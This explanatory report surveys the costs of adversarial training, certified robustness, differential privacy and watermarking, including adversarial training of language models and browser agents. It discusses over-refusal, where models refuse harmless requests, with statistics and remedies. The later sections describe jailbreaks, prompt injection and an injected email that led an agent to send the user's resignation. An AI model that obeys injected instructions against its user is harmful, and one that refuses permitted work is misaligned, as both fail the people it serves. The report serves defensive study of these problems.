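# Barriers to deploying adversarial training, certified robustness, differential privacy and model watermarking

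## The four defences and how their costs are measured

Adversarial training, certified robustness, differential privacy and watermarking are four defences for machine-learning models. Adversarial training and certified robustness make a model less likely to give a wrong output when someone has deliberately altered its input. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from a model about the data behind it. Watermarking puts a hidden mark in a model or its output that someone can check for later. Researchers have worked on all four for years, but companies have adopted them very unevenly. The usual explanations are that the defences need too much computing time or reduce accuracy too much, that the software is not ready, or that nobody has explained how to use them properly.

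### Training and serving

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, the weights, and large models have billions of them. Training is the search for good values. The developer feeds the model an example with a known answer and computes the loss, a number for how wrong the output was. The next quantity is the gradient, which tells how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

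new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

A toy model multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and *w* starts at 2, so the model outputs 4. With squared error, the loss is (4 − 6)² = 4 and the gradient is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8. A step size of 0.05 moves *w* to 2.4, so the model outputs 4.8 and the loss drops to 1.44. Real training repeats this over huge numbers of examples, for all the weights at once.

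After training, the developer freezes the weights and lets people send in new inputs, a stage called serving or inference. The developer pays a very large cost once for training and a small cost for each request served, so a defence that doubles the cost of training affects a business differently from one that doubles the cost of serving.

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather in which the next word could be "overcast" or "grey". A random number settles the choice. Some text watermarks depend on this random choice.

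The company that serves a model is often not the one that trained it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes the common pattern in which one developer trains a general-purpose model and many other firms adapt it or send it requests over the internet. A firm that only rents access has no control over the original training, so it cannot apply any defence that changes that training.

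### Four threats

The gradient is as useful to an attacker as it is to a developer. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, explain that the developer computes the gradient with respect to the weights and lowers the loss, while the attacker computes it with respect to the input and raises the loss. In the toy model, with *w* at 2.4, changing the input from 2 to 1.9 raises the loss from 1.44 to about 2.07 without changing the model. A photograph has many thousands of pixel values, and tiny changes across all of them can add up to a wrong label while the picture looks the same to a person.

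An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden answer. Researchers have made them by putting stickers on road signs and by printing spectacle frames. The attacker does not need to see the model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can fool a classifier through its ordinary interface, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. With language models, the altered input is usually text. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's restrictions, and a prompt injection is an instruction planted where the model will read it, such as in a web page or an email. Injection works because the model receives its instructions and the content it processes through the same channel.

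A second danger is that a model leaks its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record tries to find out whether the developer trained on it. Models tend to have a lower loss on examples they were trained on, so a simple version of the attack checks whether the loss on the record falls below some threshold. If the training set is a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Other attacks recover the content of the records.

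A thief can steal a model by copying its weights file, or by sending it many queries and training an imitation on the answers. Researchers call the second method model extraction. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro point out that owners often charge for queries, so a good imitation undercuts their business. They add that a stolen spam or fraud filter is easier to evade because the thief can study it at leisure.

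In the last case, a person asks the model for an essay, a photograph or a voice recording and passes it off as human work. Nobody attacks the model, which works as intended, and any harm falls on whoever reads, sees or hears the result.

### What each defence does

Adversarial training defends against manipulated inputs. The developer attacks the model during training, then trains it on the resulting adversarial examples, labelled with the correct answers. The aim is to find weights that minimize the largest loss an attacker could cause within a set limit, whereas ordinary training minimizes the loss on unaltered inputs.

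Certified robustness addresses the same threat by proving that no change to a given input, up to a stated perturbation size, *r*, can alter the model's answer. The best-known method for large models is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes the majority answer. Formal verification checks the network's arithmetic directly, but Vassilev and colleagues judge that the computation it requires and its poor scalability limit its use.

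Differential privacy (DP) defends against leakage of training data. It sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the distribution of an algorithm's outputs, so an observer can learn little about whether that record was in the data. Two numbers, ε and δ, together called the privacy budget, set how strict the limit is, with smaller values being stricter. The standard way to train a model with DP is DP-SGD, which caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise before each weight update.

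Watermarking covers two largely different techniques. An ownership watermark helps a model's owner detect theft. In the version *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) describes, the owner adds unusual marked records to the training data, which the model memorises. The owner can later query a suspect model to see whether it reproduces the expected responses. An output watermark is a hidden signal in generated text, images, audio or video that shows a model produced it, which helps expose content passed off as human work. In text, a secret key can steer the random choices between equally good words, leaving a pattern that only a holder of the key can detect.

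### Distinctions that matter later

Adversarial training gives *empirical* robustness, measured by robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs a model still gets right under a stated set of attacks. Certified methods give *proven* robustness, measured by certified accuracy, which is the share it gets right with a proof that no change up to size *r* alters the answer. For the same model and the same permitted changes, robust accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack may lower it, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. With randomized smoothing, the lower bound holds with high probability because it relies on sampling. Later attacks have often lowered reported robust accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues recount how one group of researchers got past 13 published defences using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. A proof covers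 only the kind and size of change it specifies, so a certificate for small shifts in pixel values does not cover an attack that uses a sticker.

Both kinds of number depend on a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. A "white-box" attacker has full knowledge of the system, while a "black-box" attacker can do little more than send queries.

DP protects the records a developer trained on. It does not hide what a user types into a chatbot from the company that runs it, or protect a confidential document that the model reads while answering. Encryption can keep data secret during computation, and Cavallaro and De Cristofaro describe schemes that compute on data without decrypting it. However, encryption does not stop a finished model from leaking what it has memorised. DP also does not keep the model itself secret, because it offers no guarantee against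 model extraction.

An ownership watermark helps identify who made a suspect model, while an output watermark helps determine whether a model produced a suspect text, such as an essay. Output watermarks provide limited evidence. Anthropic notes that its text watermark cannot distinguish text the model wrote from text it heavily edited, and that the absence of a watermark does not show that a human wrote the text.

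### The four barriers

*Extra computation* is the easiest barrier to quantify. The natural measure is the ratio of computation with the defence to computation without it, taken separately for training and serving. The two ratios can be very different. Adversarial training has to run an attack for every batch of examples, so nearly all of its extra computation happens during training. Randomized smoothing has to run the model on many copies of each input, so much of its extra computation is repeated with every request. A text watermark adds little computation. Anthropic describes the effect on speed as negligible, because the method only changes where the random numbers come from.

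*Lost accuracy* is the drop in clean accuracy, the share of unattacked inputs a model gets right. If a classifier labels 95 of 100 unattacked images correctly without a defence and 87 with adversarial training, the loss is eight percentage points. This average can hide the fact that the errors fall mostly on one group of people or one kind of image. A chatbot prompt may have no single right answer, so developers compare benchmark scores or users' ratings instead.

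| Defence | Threat | Where the extra computation falls | How well it works: usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Manipulated inputs | Training | Robust accuracy |
| Certified robustness | Manipulated inputs | Serving for randomized smoothing; often training too | Certified accuracy at size *r* |
| Differential privacy (DP-SGD) | Leakage of training data | Training | ε and δ; success of membership inference |
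| Ownership watermark | Theft of the model | Mostly training | Share of marks recovered; false positive rate |
| Output watermark | Generated content passed off as human | Serving, very little | Share of marked content detected; false positive rate |

The false positive rate in the table is the share of unmarked items that a detector flags. It matters as much as the detection rate, because a detector can reach a 100% detection rate by flagging everything.

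Measures of cost should be reported alongside measures of protection, since a developer can nearly always reduce a defence's cost by weakening it. Training against a weak attack takes less computation than training against a strong one, but produces a less robust model. A large ε preserves more accuracy but provides less privacy. A claim that a defence lowers accuracy by three points therefore means very little without the *r* or ε used. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in the field are routinely impossible to compare because papers start from different assumptions and methods. They propose plotting accuracy and protection together for each method.

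*Immature tools* are harder to measure. One way is to test how many published defences still work when other people use them. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) took roughly this approach in *Landseer*. They surveyed 35 defences covering robustness, privacy, watermarking and several other aims, checked whether the code ran and matched its reported results, and tried to fit each one into a common pipeline. They brought 11 into their system. That share, under a third, probably understates how many defences work alone, because a tool can run well by itself and still be hard to connect to others, but it is a fair guide for a company that needs several at once. Another way is to audit software libraries. Waheed and colleagues examined 11 and found that most were easy enough to use but none covered security, privacy and fairness together.

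*Missing guidance* means that a developer who has working code and is willing to accept a defence's drawbacks still cannot find out which setting to use, such as how large *r* should be for a medical scanner or how small ε should be for private messages. Guidance is missing if no document recommends a setting for the case at hand and explains how to check the result. General descriptions are not enough. For example, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers attacks and defences thoroughly, but it is voluntary and, by design, leaves open how an organisation should decide what risk to accept.

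### What "deployed" means

People use "deployed" for at least three situations. A *research release* is a paper, code library or set of weights that anyone may pick up, but that no product has to use. One example is VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained with DP. An *optional feature* is part of a working service, but only for customers who switch it on. In October, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that developers using OpenAI's programming interface could opt in to its text watermark. A *default* applies to users without their having to do anything. The same article reported that text from ChatGPT in the European Union would carry the watermark within weeks. Only a default is good evidence that a barrier has fallen, since an optional feature may have hardly any users.

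Parts of one defence can also be at different stages of deployment. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text from supported Claude models carries a watermark worldwide, but the detector is in private preview for eligible organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers.

By late 2026 the four defences differed widely in how far they had been deployed. Some developers of language models were using adversarial training on their products, but for image classifiers it was still mainly a research method. Certified robustness was hardly used outside research. A few large systems used differential privacy, but the language models trained with it were mostly research releases. Ownership watermarks were rare, while output watermarks were the most widely deployed of all the defences. Jonniaux (2026) reported in *AI Act* that from 2 December European law required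 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to mark what they produce.

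## Adversarial training of classifiers

Most of what researchers know about the cost of adversarial training comes from image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the objective that developers still use:

min over θ of the average, over all (x, y), of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −r and r

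Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the change an attacker adds, and L for the loss. The inner "max" is the attacker's search for the most harmful permitted change, and the outer "min" is the developer's search for weights that withstand it.

The limit r applies to each pixel value separately. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually let each value change by up to 8 levels on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, which they write as 8/255. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual limit is 4/255.

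### One training step

Developers cannot solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so they approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several small steps. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels each on CIFAR-10, with r set to 8 levels.

For a pixel value that starts at 120, the attack begins at a random point in the permitted range, say 123. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and uses only the sign. If a higher value would raise the loss, the attack increases the pixel value by 2, to 125. If the sign stays the same, the next steps lead to 127 and then 129. This exceeds the limit of 128, so the attack cuts the value back to 128, which is the "projection" in projected gradient descent. The attack changes all 3,072 values in the image at once in this way, and it recomputes the gradient at every step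 because the best direction changes as the image does. After the seventh step, the developer feeds the altered image to the model with its original label and updates the weights as usual.

PGD could in principle find only a mediocre attack and miss a nearby change to the image that raises the loss much more. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, but it proves nothing about other kinds of attack.

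### What the attack steps cost

An ordinary update takes one forward pass through the network to get the output and one backward pass to get the gradient. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, count one extra pass of each kind for every attack step, so an update with K attack steps takes about 1 + K times the usual compute, or eleven times for the common choice of K = 10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give a figure of nine times for ten steps, probably because an attack step does not need gradients for the weights.

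The multiplier also leaves out the expense of the bigger network that a robust classifier needs. The network has to be bigger because it must separate whole regions around the training images, not just the images themselves. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some of them predicted the same class for every image, even though ordinary training of the same networks worked. A bigger network also costs more to run for each request, so adversarial training raises serving costs too.

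These computing demands limited the method's use on larger images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained on ImageNet with single-step attacks, but this training gave no protection against multi-step attacks. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first PGD training on ImageNet, which used 53 machines, each with one graphics processor.

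### Cheaper versions and how they fail

An obvious way to reduce computation is to take one big step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the maximum amount r in the direction of the gradient's sign. This gives the worst possible change if the loss is linear across the permitted range, but may give a weak one if the loss curves.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with FGSM and then attacked it with 50-step PGD. Clean accuracy was 85.18%, but robust accuracy was 0.00%. The model had learned to resist only the single-step attack, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. Starting the step from a random point raised robust accuracy to 44.01%, and a slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. A step of 16/255 reduced it to 0.00% again.

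"Free" adversarial training saves computation in another way. It uses a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the image, then updates both at once. The developer trains on each batch several times in a row and makes proportionally fewer passes over the whole dataset, so the total computation is about the same as for ordinary training.

Wong and colleagues applied the same general speed-ups, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a better schedule of step sizes, to three methods of adversarial training. Training took 69 minutes with seven-step PGD, 21 with the "free" method and 12 with FGSM using a random start. PGD still produced the most robust model, with 50.69% accuracy under attack, against about 46% for the other two. The speed-ups reduced training time more than the choice of attack did. Mądry and colleagues' original PGD training had taken about 83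 hours, though on a different network.

A random start does not eliminate catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the collapse returns at larger values of r. It argues that a random start helps because it makes the average change shorter, and the straight-line approximation holds better over a shorter distance. In the experiments of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed the collapse from the 20th pass over the data to the 70th. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), Mehouachi and Jabari suspect that the collapse happens when the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels while the attack moves all of them by the full amount, but they say the basic mechanism is still elusive.

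Clean accuracy can look healthy throughout training. Only a multi-step attack reveals the problem, so developers have to run one regularly and stop training in time. However, stopping early left Wong and colleagues' plain FGSM model with 38.86% robust accuracy but only 71.14% clean accuracy.

### Clean and robust accuracy

The standard benchmark is RobustBench, a public leaderboard and library of robust image classifiers. It tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Anyone who finds a stronger attack can submit it, and RobustBench then lists the lower figure as the "best known" robust accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 list, MeanSparse ranks second because it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack. Five published defences at the bottom of the list have less than 8% robust accuracy.

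*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses milder attacks than AutoAttack for its main comparison because AutoAttack pushes nearly every model without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. It also cites an earlier complaint that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect. Developers may also run into software problems. RobustBench lets them load a robust model in a few lines of code, but its package page warns that automatic downloads may not work in the stable release.

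A 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues leads on CIFAR-10. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) noted in July that the newest model on RobustBench was also from 2024, so the leaderboard had gone about two years without a newer model. Work on ordinary-sized networks continues, but their robust accuracy is much lower. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares add-on defences on one popular mid-sized network, where they keep about 48 to 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks.

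The top ImageNet leaderboard entry in Bunzel's data has 62.12% robust accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already reported much higher robust accuracy for a model with a billion weights.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (r = 8/255), no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
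| CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues, single-step | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet (r = 4/255), best model before Wang and colleagues | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet, Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The leading CIFAR-10 model appears to lose only about one percentage point of clean accuracy, but the table compares it with an undefended model of a smaller, older design. Bunzel compared the robust models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Against the best ordinary classifier of any design, the losses were 12.0, 17.9 and 29.5 points. Bunzel complains that papers on robustness rarely include an ordinary model as a baseline, so a company reading them cannot tell whether 84% clean accuracy means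 a loss of two points or ten.

### What more computation buys

Between 2017 and 2023 the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 went from 44% to 71%. Debenedetti and colleagues wanted to know how far computing power could carry this progress. They trained 320 models, varying the size of the network, the number of attack steps, the loss and the data, and fitted a curve to the best results:

robust accuracy = C × (training computation)^0.01

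The exponent is so small that ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by only about 1.02, which would take a model from 50% to roughly 51%, while the electricity bill grows almost in proportion to the computation. They conclude that extra computation helps much less in adversarial training than in ordinary training. They also found some of the top methods hard to reproduce exactly, which suggests the recipes may not be mature.

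However, their experiments used at most one million synthetic images (pictures from a generative model, added to the training set). Bartoldson and colleagues used up to 100 million to fit their own curves, and varied the quality of the images as well. One of their formulas, for the case of perfect synthetic images, is:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they get. The curves showed that earlier researchers had trained oversized networks on too few images. With a better balance, the team matched the previous record using 20% less training computation, and with a larger budget they set the new record.

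The same curves level off near 90% robust accuracy on images 32 pixels wide. The team estimates that reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors. That is nearly a billion times the computation used for their record model, which took a little over 10^21 operations. They conclude that the field needs better algorithms and network designs.

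Wang and colleagues found a way to do large-scale adversarial training with less computation. They did most of the training on shrunken images with a one- or two-step attack, then trained briefly on full-sized images with a three-step attack. Their largest run used about 12 times the computation of the previous best ImageNet model, and they estimate that the conventional method would have needed about 250 times that model's computation. Robust accuracy rose by 11.4 points. With an exponent of 0.01, a twelvefold increase in computation should have added about 1.5 points. This suggests that the exponent is so small largely because the datasets are small. It does not refute the CIFAR-10 curve, because the two datasets are different and Wang and colleagues also had about a thousand times more images than ImageNet offers.

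Large projects have also kept the number of attack steps low. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes adversarial training of an image-and-text model on about a billion web images with two to four steps. By the 1 + K rule, this takes three to five times the computation of ordinary training, compared with eleven times for ten steps.

### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Some researchers think the loss of clean accuracy is inherent to adversarial training. Bunzel credits the theoretical case for this view to a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and colleagues, which starts from the premise that some information in an image is useful but fragile.

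Suppose a classifier must tell two equally common classes apart. One strong feature points to the right class 95% of the time, and a small change cannot flip it. There are also thousands of weak features, each shifted very slightly towards the right class. Together they are almost always right, but an attacker who can move every one of them by twice that shift can make them look exactly like those of the other class. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% accuracy both on clean inputs and under attack. To do better on clean inputs, a classifier has to follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one, and the attacker can create that disagreement. In this example, a classifier with 99% accuracy on clean inputs can have at most 19% accuracy under attack.

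The mathematics is sound, but it applies to real images only if they fit its assumptions. If images of different classes always differed by more than 2r in at least one pixel value, some classifier would classify every image correctly, with or without an attack. People also recognize photographs despite most small changes, so a classifier much better than today's models must exist for them.

Within one training recipe, developers often face a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. TRADES, a widely used training loss, adds the loss on the clean image to a penalty for predictions that change when the image is attacked. Giving the penalty more weight typically raises robustness but lowers clean accuracy. A better recipe can improve both. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports a different loss that beat TRADES on CIFAR-100 by 2.54 points of clean accuracy and 1.12 points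 of robust accuracy. As Wang and colleagues enlarged their models and data, clean accuracy rose from 73.0% to 83.3%, and robust accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 52.5% to 68.2%. On RobustBench, MixedNUTS, which blends an ordinary classifier with a robust one, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. However, it has to run both networks for every request, and its clean accuracy is still below the 99.5% that the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers reach.

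The argument that robustness inherently reduces accuracy also rests on data. A robust classifier has to learn a more complicated boundary, so it needs more examples and will do worse if the dataset is fixed. Synthetic images can meet much of this need. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model only on synthetic images and got 71.7% robust accuracy, more than any earlier model on the leaderboard. But this requires a good image generator, which may be difficult to build for, say, scans of a rare disease. Where data is scarce, the need for more examples is probably the hardest part of the argument to answer.

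An attack can also change what the picture shows, and with a large enough r it is bound to. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can move every pixel by more than half the brightness scale can turn any photograph plain grey. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the same problem at the usual limit of 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked test images, out of 10,000, that the team's best model had misclassified. They judged 727 invalid, either because the object had become unrecognizable or because the picture now seemed to show something else, such as a deer instead of a horse. Assuming that people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to where the scaling curves level off. Training on invalid images would teach the model wrong labels, and the team has preliminary evidence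 that attacks during training produce such images too.

The study was small, with three raters, all from the team that built the model, and the attacks targeted the model rather than the raters. Even so, the invalid images account for only about 7 of the 26 points that the model is missing. Without them, its robust accuracy would be 79.49%, still far below what people manage. The evidence suggests that a modest part of the loss is built into the test and that most of it comes from limited data, computation and training methods. That larger part can be reduced, but so far only at great expense.

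### Why robustness does not carry over

Researchers also use limits that apply to the whole image. One caps the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On CIFAR-10 the usual cap is 0.5, with brightness running from 0 to 1. This rule lets an attacker change one of the image's 3,072 values by about 127 levels, sixteen times what the 8/255 limit permits, if the others stay the same. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74, more than three times the cap. Each rule therefore permits changes that the other forbids, and training under one rule does not penalize mistakes on changes outside it.

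Wang and colleagues compared ImageNet models trained only with the per-pixel limit. One strong earlier model kept 57.7% robust accuracy under that limit, 47.0% under a limit on the Euclidean length of the change, and 22.2% under a limit on the sum of the absolute changes. The three tests may not be equally severe, which could explain some of the drop. Their own largest model scored 71.0%, 70.4% and 46.7% on the same tests. Network design also matters. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) changed the training scheme and the layers that first process the image, and robustness improved more against kinds of change the model had not trained on than against the kind it had.

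All of these limits describe small numerical changes to pixels, so a good score on RobustBench is weak evidence of robustness to attacks such as stickers on road signs. A developer can train against several kinds of change at once, but must still guess what attackers will try, and each kind needs its own attack steps, which further increases computation.

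## Adversarial training of language models

The standard attack on an image classifier changes every pixel value slightly. Text cannot be changed this way because a language model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, and an attacker cannot type something halfway between "cat" and "dog". *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls direct interpolation of tokens meaningless. An attacker can still use the gradient to guess which replacement tokens might raise the loss, but has to run the model on the candidates to find out.

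Training a language model on token-search attacks takes a lot of computation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted the operations in a well-known attack that tries 128 candidate prompts at every step. One step takes about as much computation as 131 forward passes through the model. A PGD step takes about as much as three, because a backward pass requires roughly twice the computation of a forward pass. A developer training on such attacks would have to run the search for every harmful request, and repeat it as the weights changed.

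Text also has no agreed counterpart to the limit *r*. The number of words changed is a poor measure of the change in meaning, since inserting "not" can reverse a sentence and a complete rewording can preserve it. A jailbreak may surround a harmful request with pages of role-play, and the model should still refuse. In practice, the developer's choice of attacks determines which changes are permitted, so a robustness figure for a language model usually applies to a list of attacks rather than to all changes up to a given size.

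### Perturbing the embeddings

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. These numbers can change gradually, so PGD works on them. Continuous adversarial training takes a harmful request, shifts each token's embedding by a Euclidean distance of up to *r* in the direction that makes a harmful answer most likely, and then updates the weights so that the model refuses anyway. The shifted embeddings generally don't match real tokens, so nobody could type the prompt that the model trains on.

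Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the objective in a form equivalent to this:

total loss = α × average of [log p(harmful answer) − log p(safe answer)] + average of [−log p(good answer)]

The first average, the adversarial loss, covers harmful requests with shifted embeddings. Here p is the probability the model gives to an answer. If the harmful answer is four times as likely as the safe one, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. If training reverses the ratio, the loss falls to −1.39. A model could lower this loss by refusing every request, so the second average, the utility loss, covers ordinary requests and rewards good answers to them. The number α sets the balance between the two losses.

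It is not obvious why training on prompts that nobody can type should help against prompts that people do type. Fu and Wang study a much simpler system, a stripped-down transformer that solves linear regression problems, and prove an upper bound on its error under attack that shrinks as the permitted change to the embeddings grows. But their formula implies that, with the embedding table held fixed, a large enough *r* pushes the system's prediction towards zero for every input. Attacks have little effect on such a system, but it is useless, much like a chatbot that refuses every request.

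They also trained six real models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Training took 5.6 to 16.5 minutes per model, partly because they trained small add-on matrices and left most of the original weights unchanged. The table shows results before and after training. Attack success is the share of attack attempts that produced a harmful answer. Answer quality is how often a judge model preferred the model's answer over one from an older OpenAI model, after correcting for length.

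| Model | Token-search attack | Attack by a model that rewrites prompts | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
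| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

So the training takes little compute, at least for models of this size, and the main drawback is that it makes ordinary answers worse. Mistral went from beating the older model nine times in ten to losing to it five times in six.

Fu and Wang's own variant adds a penalty that evens out how strongly the embedding table stretches different directions. It kept Vicuna's answer quality at 65.1%, although attacks succeeded somewhat more often. Llama-3.1's quality fell further, to 29.7%. The variant also gave the adversarial loss less weight (an α of 0.1 instead of 0.5), which may explain some of the gain, since changing the strength of the new penalty made little difference.

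Another improvement, MixAT, mixes shifted embeddings with some real attack prompts. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, compared published versions of continuous training and MixAT on Zephyr-7B. Token search succeeded 77.5% of the time with no defence, 15% after continuous training and 0% after MixAT. MixAT takes about as long to run as continuous training.

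### Refusing harmless requests

A model trained to refuse attacks may also refuse harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues observed this when they changed continuous training to put more weight on the harmful prompts that the model currently handled worst. On Llama-3-8B, one version reduced average attack success from 6.25% to zero, but the share of 40 simple harmless queries that the model answered also fell, from 100% to 65%. Its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell by just 0.6 points, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the problem.

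A second version recalculates the weighting at every training step. On the same model, it kept harmless answers at 100%, with attack success at 4.5%. But on Zephyr-7B, combined with a base method that doesn't train on ordinary requests, it reduced harmless answers from 97.5% to 47.5%. The side effect seems hard to predict from one model to the next.

Ordinary benchmarks miss over-refusal because few of their questions sound dangerous. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) used XSTest, a set of harmless requests worded to resemble unsafe ones, like a question about how to kill a computer process. Two defences that add protective text to the prompt refused under 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions, but raised refusals on XSTest by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points.

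*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless wording that also appears in harmful training examples. Words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" are routine in database work, but a model may learn to treat them as signs of danger. Adding harmless training examples with the same wording reduced over-refusal much more than adding generic ones. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) targets prompts that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. The method samples four responses to each prompt and trains on one that is not a refusal. With the 8-billion-weight model, this produced a usable example for 91% of the prompts without human writers.

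Developers can also edit a model's weights directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VA*, found that models represent "this request is safe" and "I will answer" along nearly perpendicular directions, so the second hardly depends on the first. Strengthening the tendency to refuse therefore increases refusals of safe and unsafe requests alike. Their edit aligns the two directions. Across 12 models, it balanced refusing unsafe requests and answering safe ones better than earlier edits of this kind, and it kept about 96% of the models' performance on other tasks.

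Over-refusal does not seem to be an unavoidable consequence of robustness. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model refused about 41% of harmless requests and still complied with nearly 12% of harmful ones, so frequent refusals do not guarantee safety. But a comparison across models cannot rule out a trade-off within each one, because some developers train better than others, which could hide it.

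Laboratories report progress on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Anthropic tested its models as coding assistants that month. Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of permitted ones, many of which involved security tools. Claude Opus 5 was more permissive, refusing 83.6% of malicious requests and helping with 99.7% of permitted ones. Some trade-off therefore remains, but in this test it affected only a few in every hundred permitted requests.

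### Training browser agents against injected instructions

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as opening web pages or sending emails. Prompt injection is especially dangerous for agents because it can make them act against their users.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trains the agent in its browser. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior succeeds. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator returns the reasoning and actions the agent would produce in response, and the attacker revises its attempt several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outside attackers because it can see the agent's reasoning. In one attack it found, an email in the user's inbox led the agent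 to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that currently succeed against it. Image classifiers face new attacks in every training batch, but the agent is retrained when a new class of attack is discovered. OpenAI calls the process continuous but gives no schedule. By December 2025, one round had produced a new version of the agent for all Atlas users. OpenAI's account doesn't include attack success rates from before or after the update, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections.

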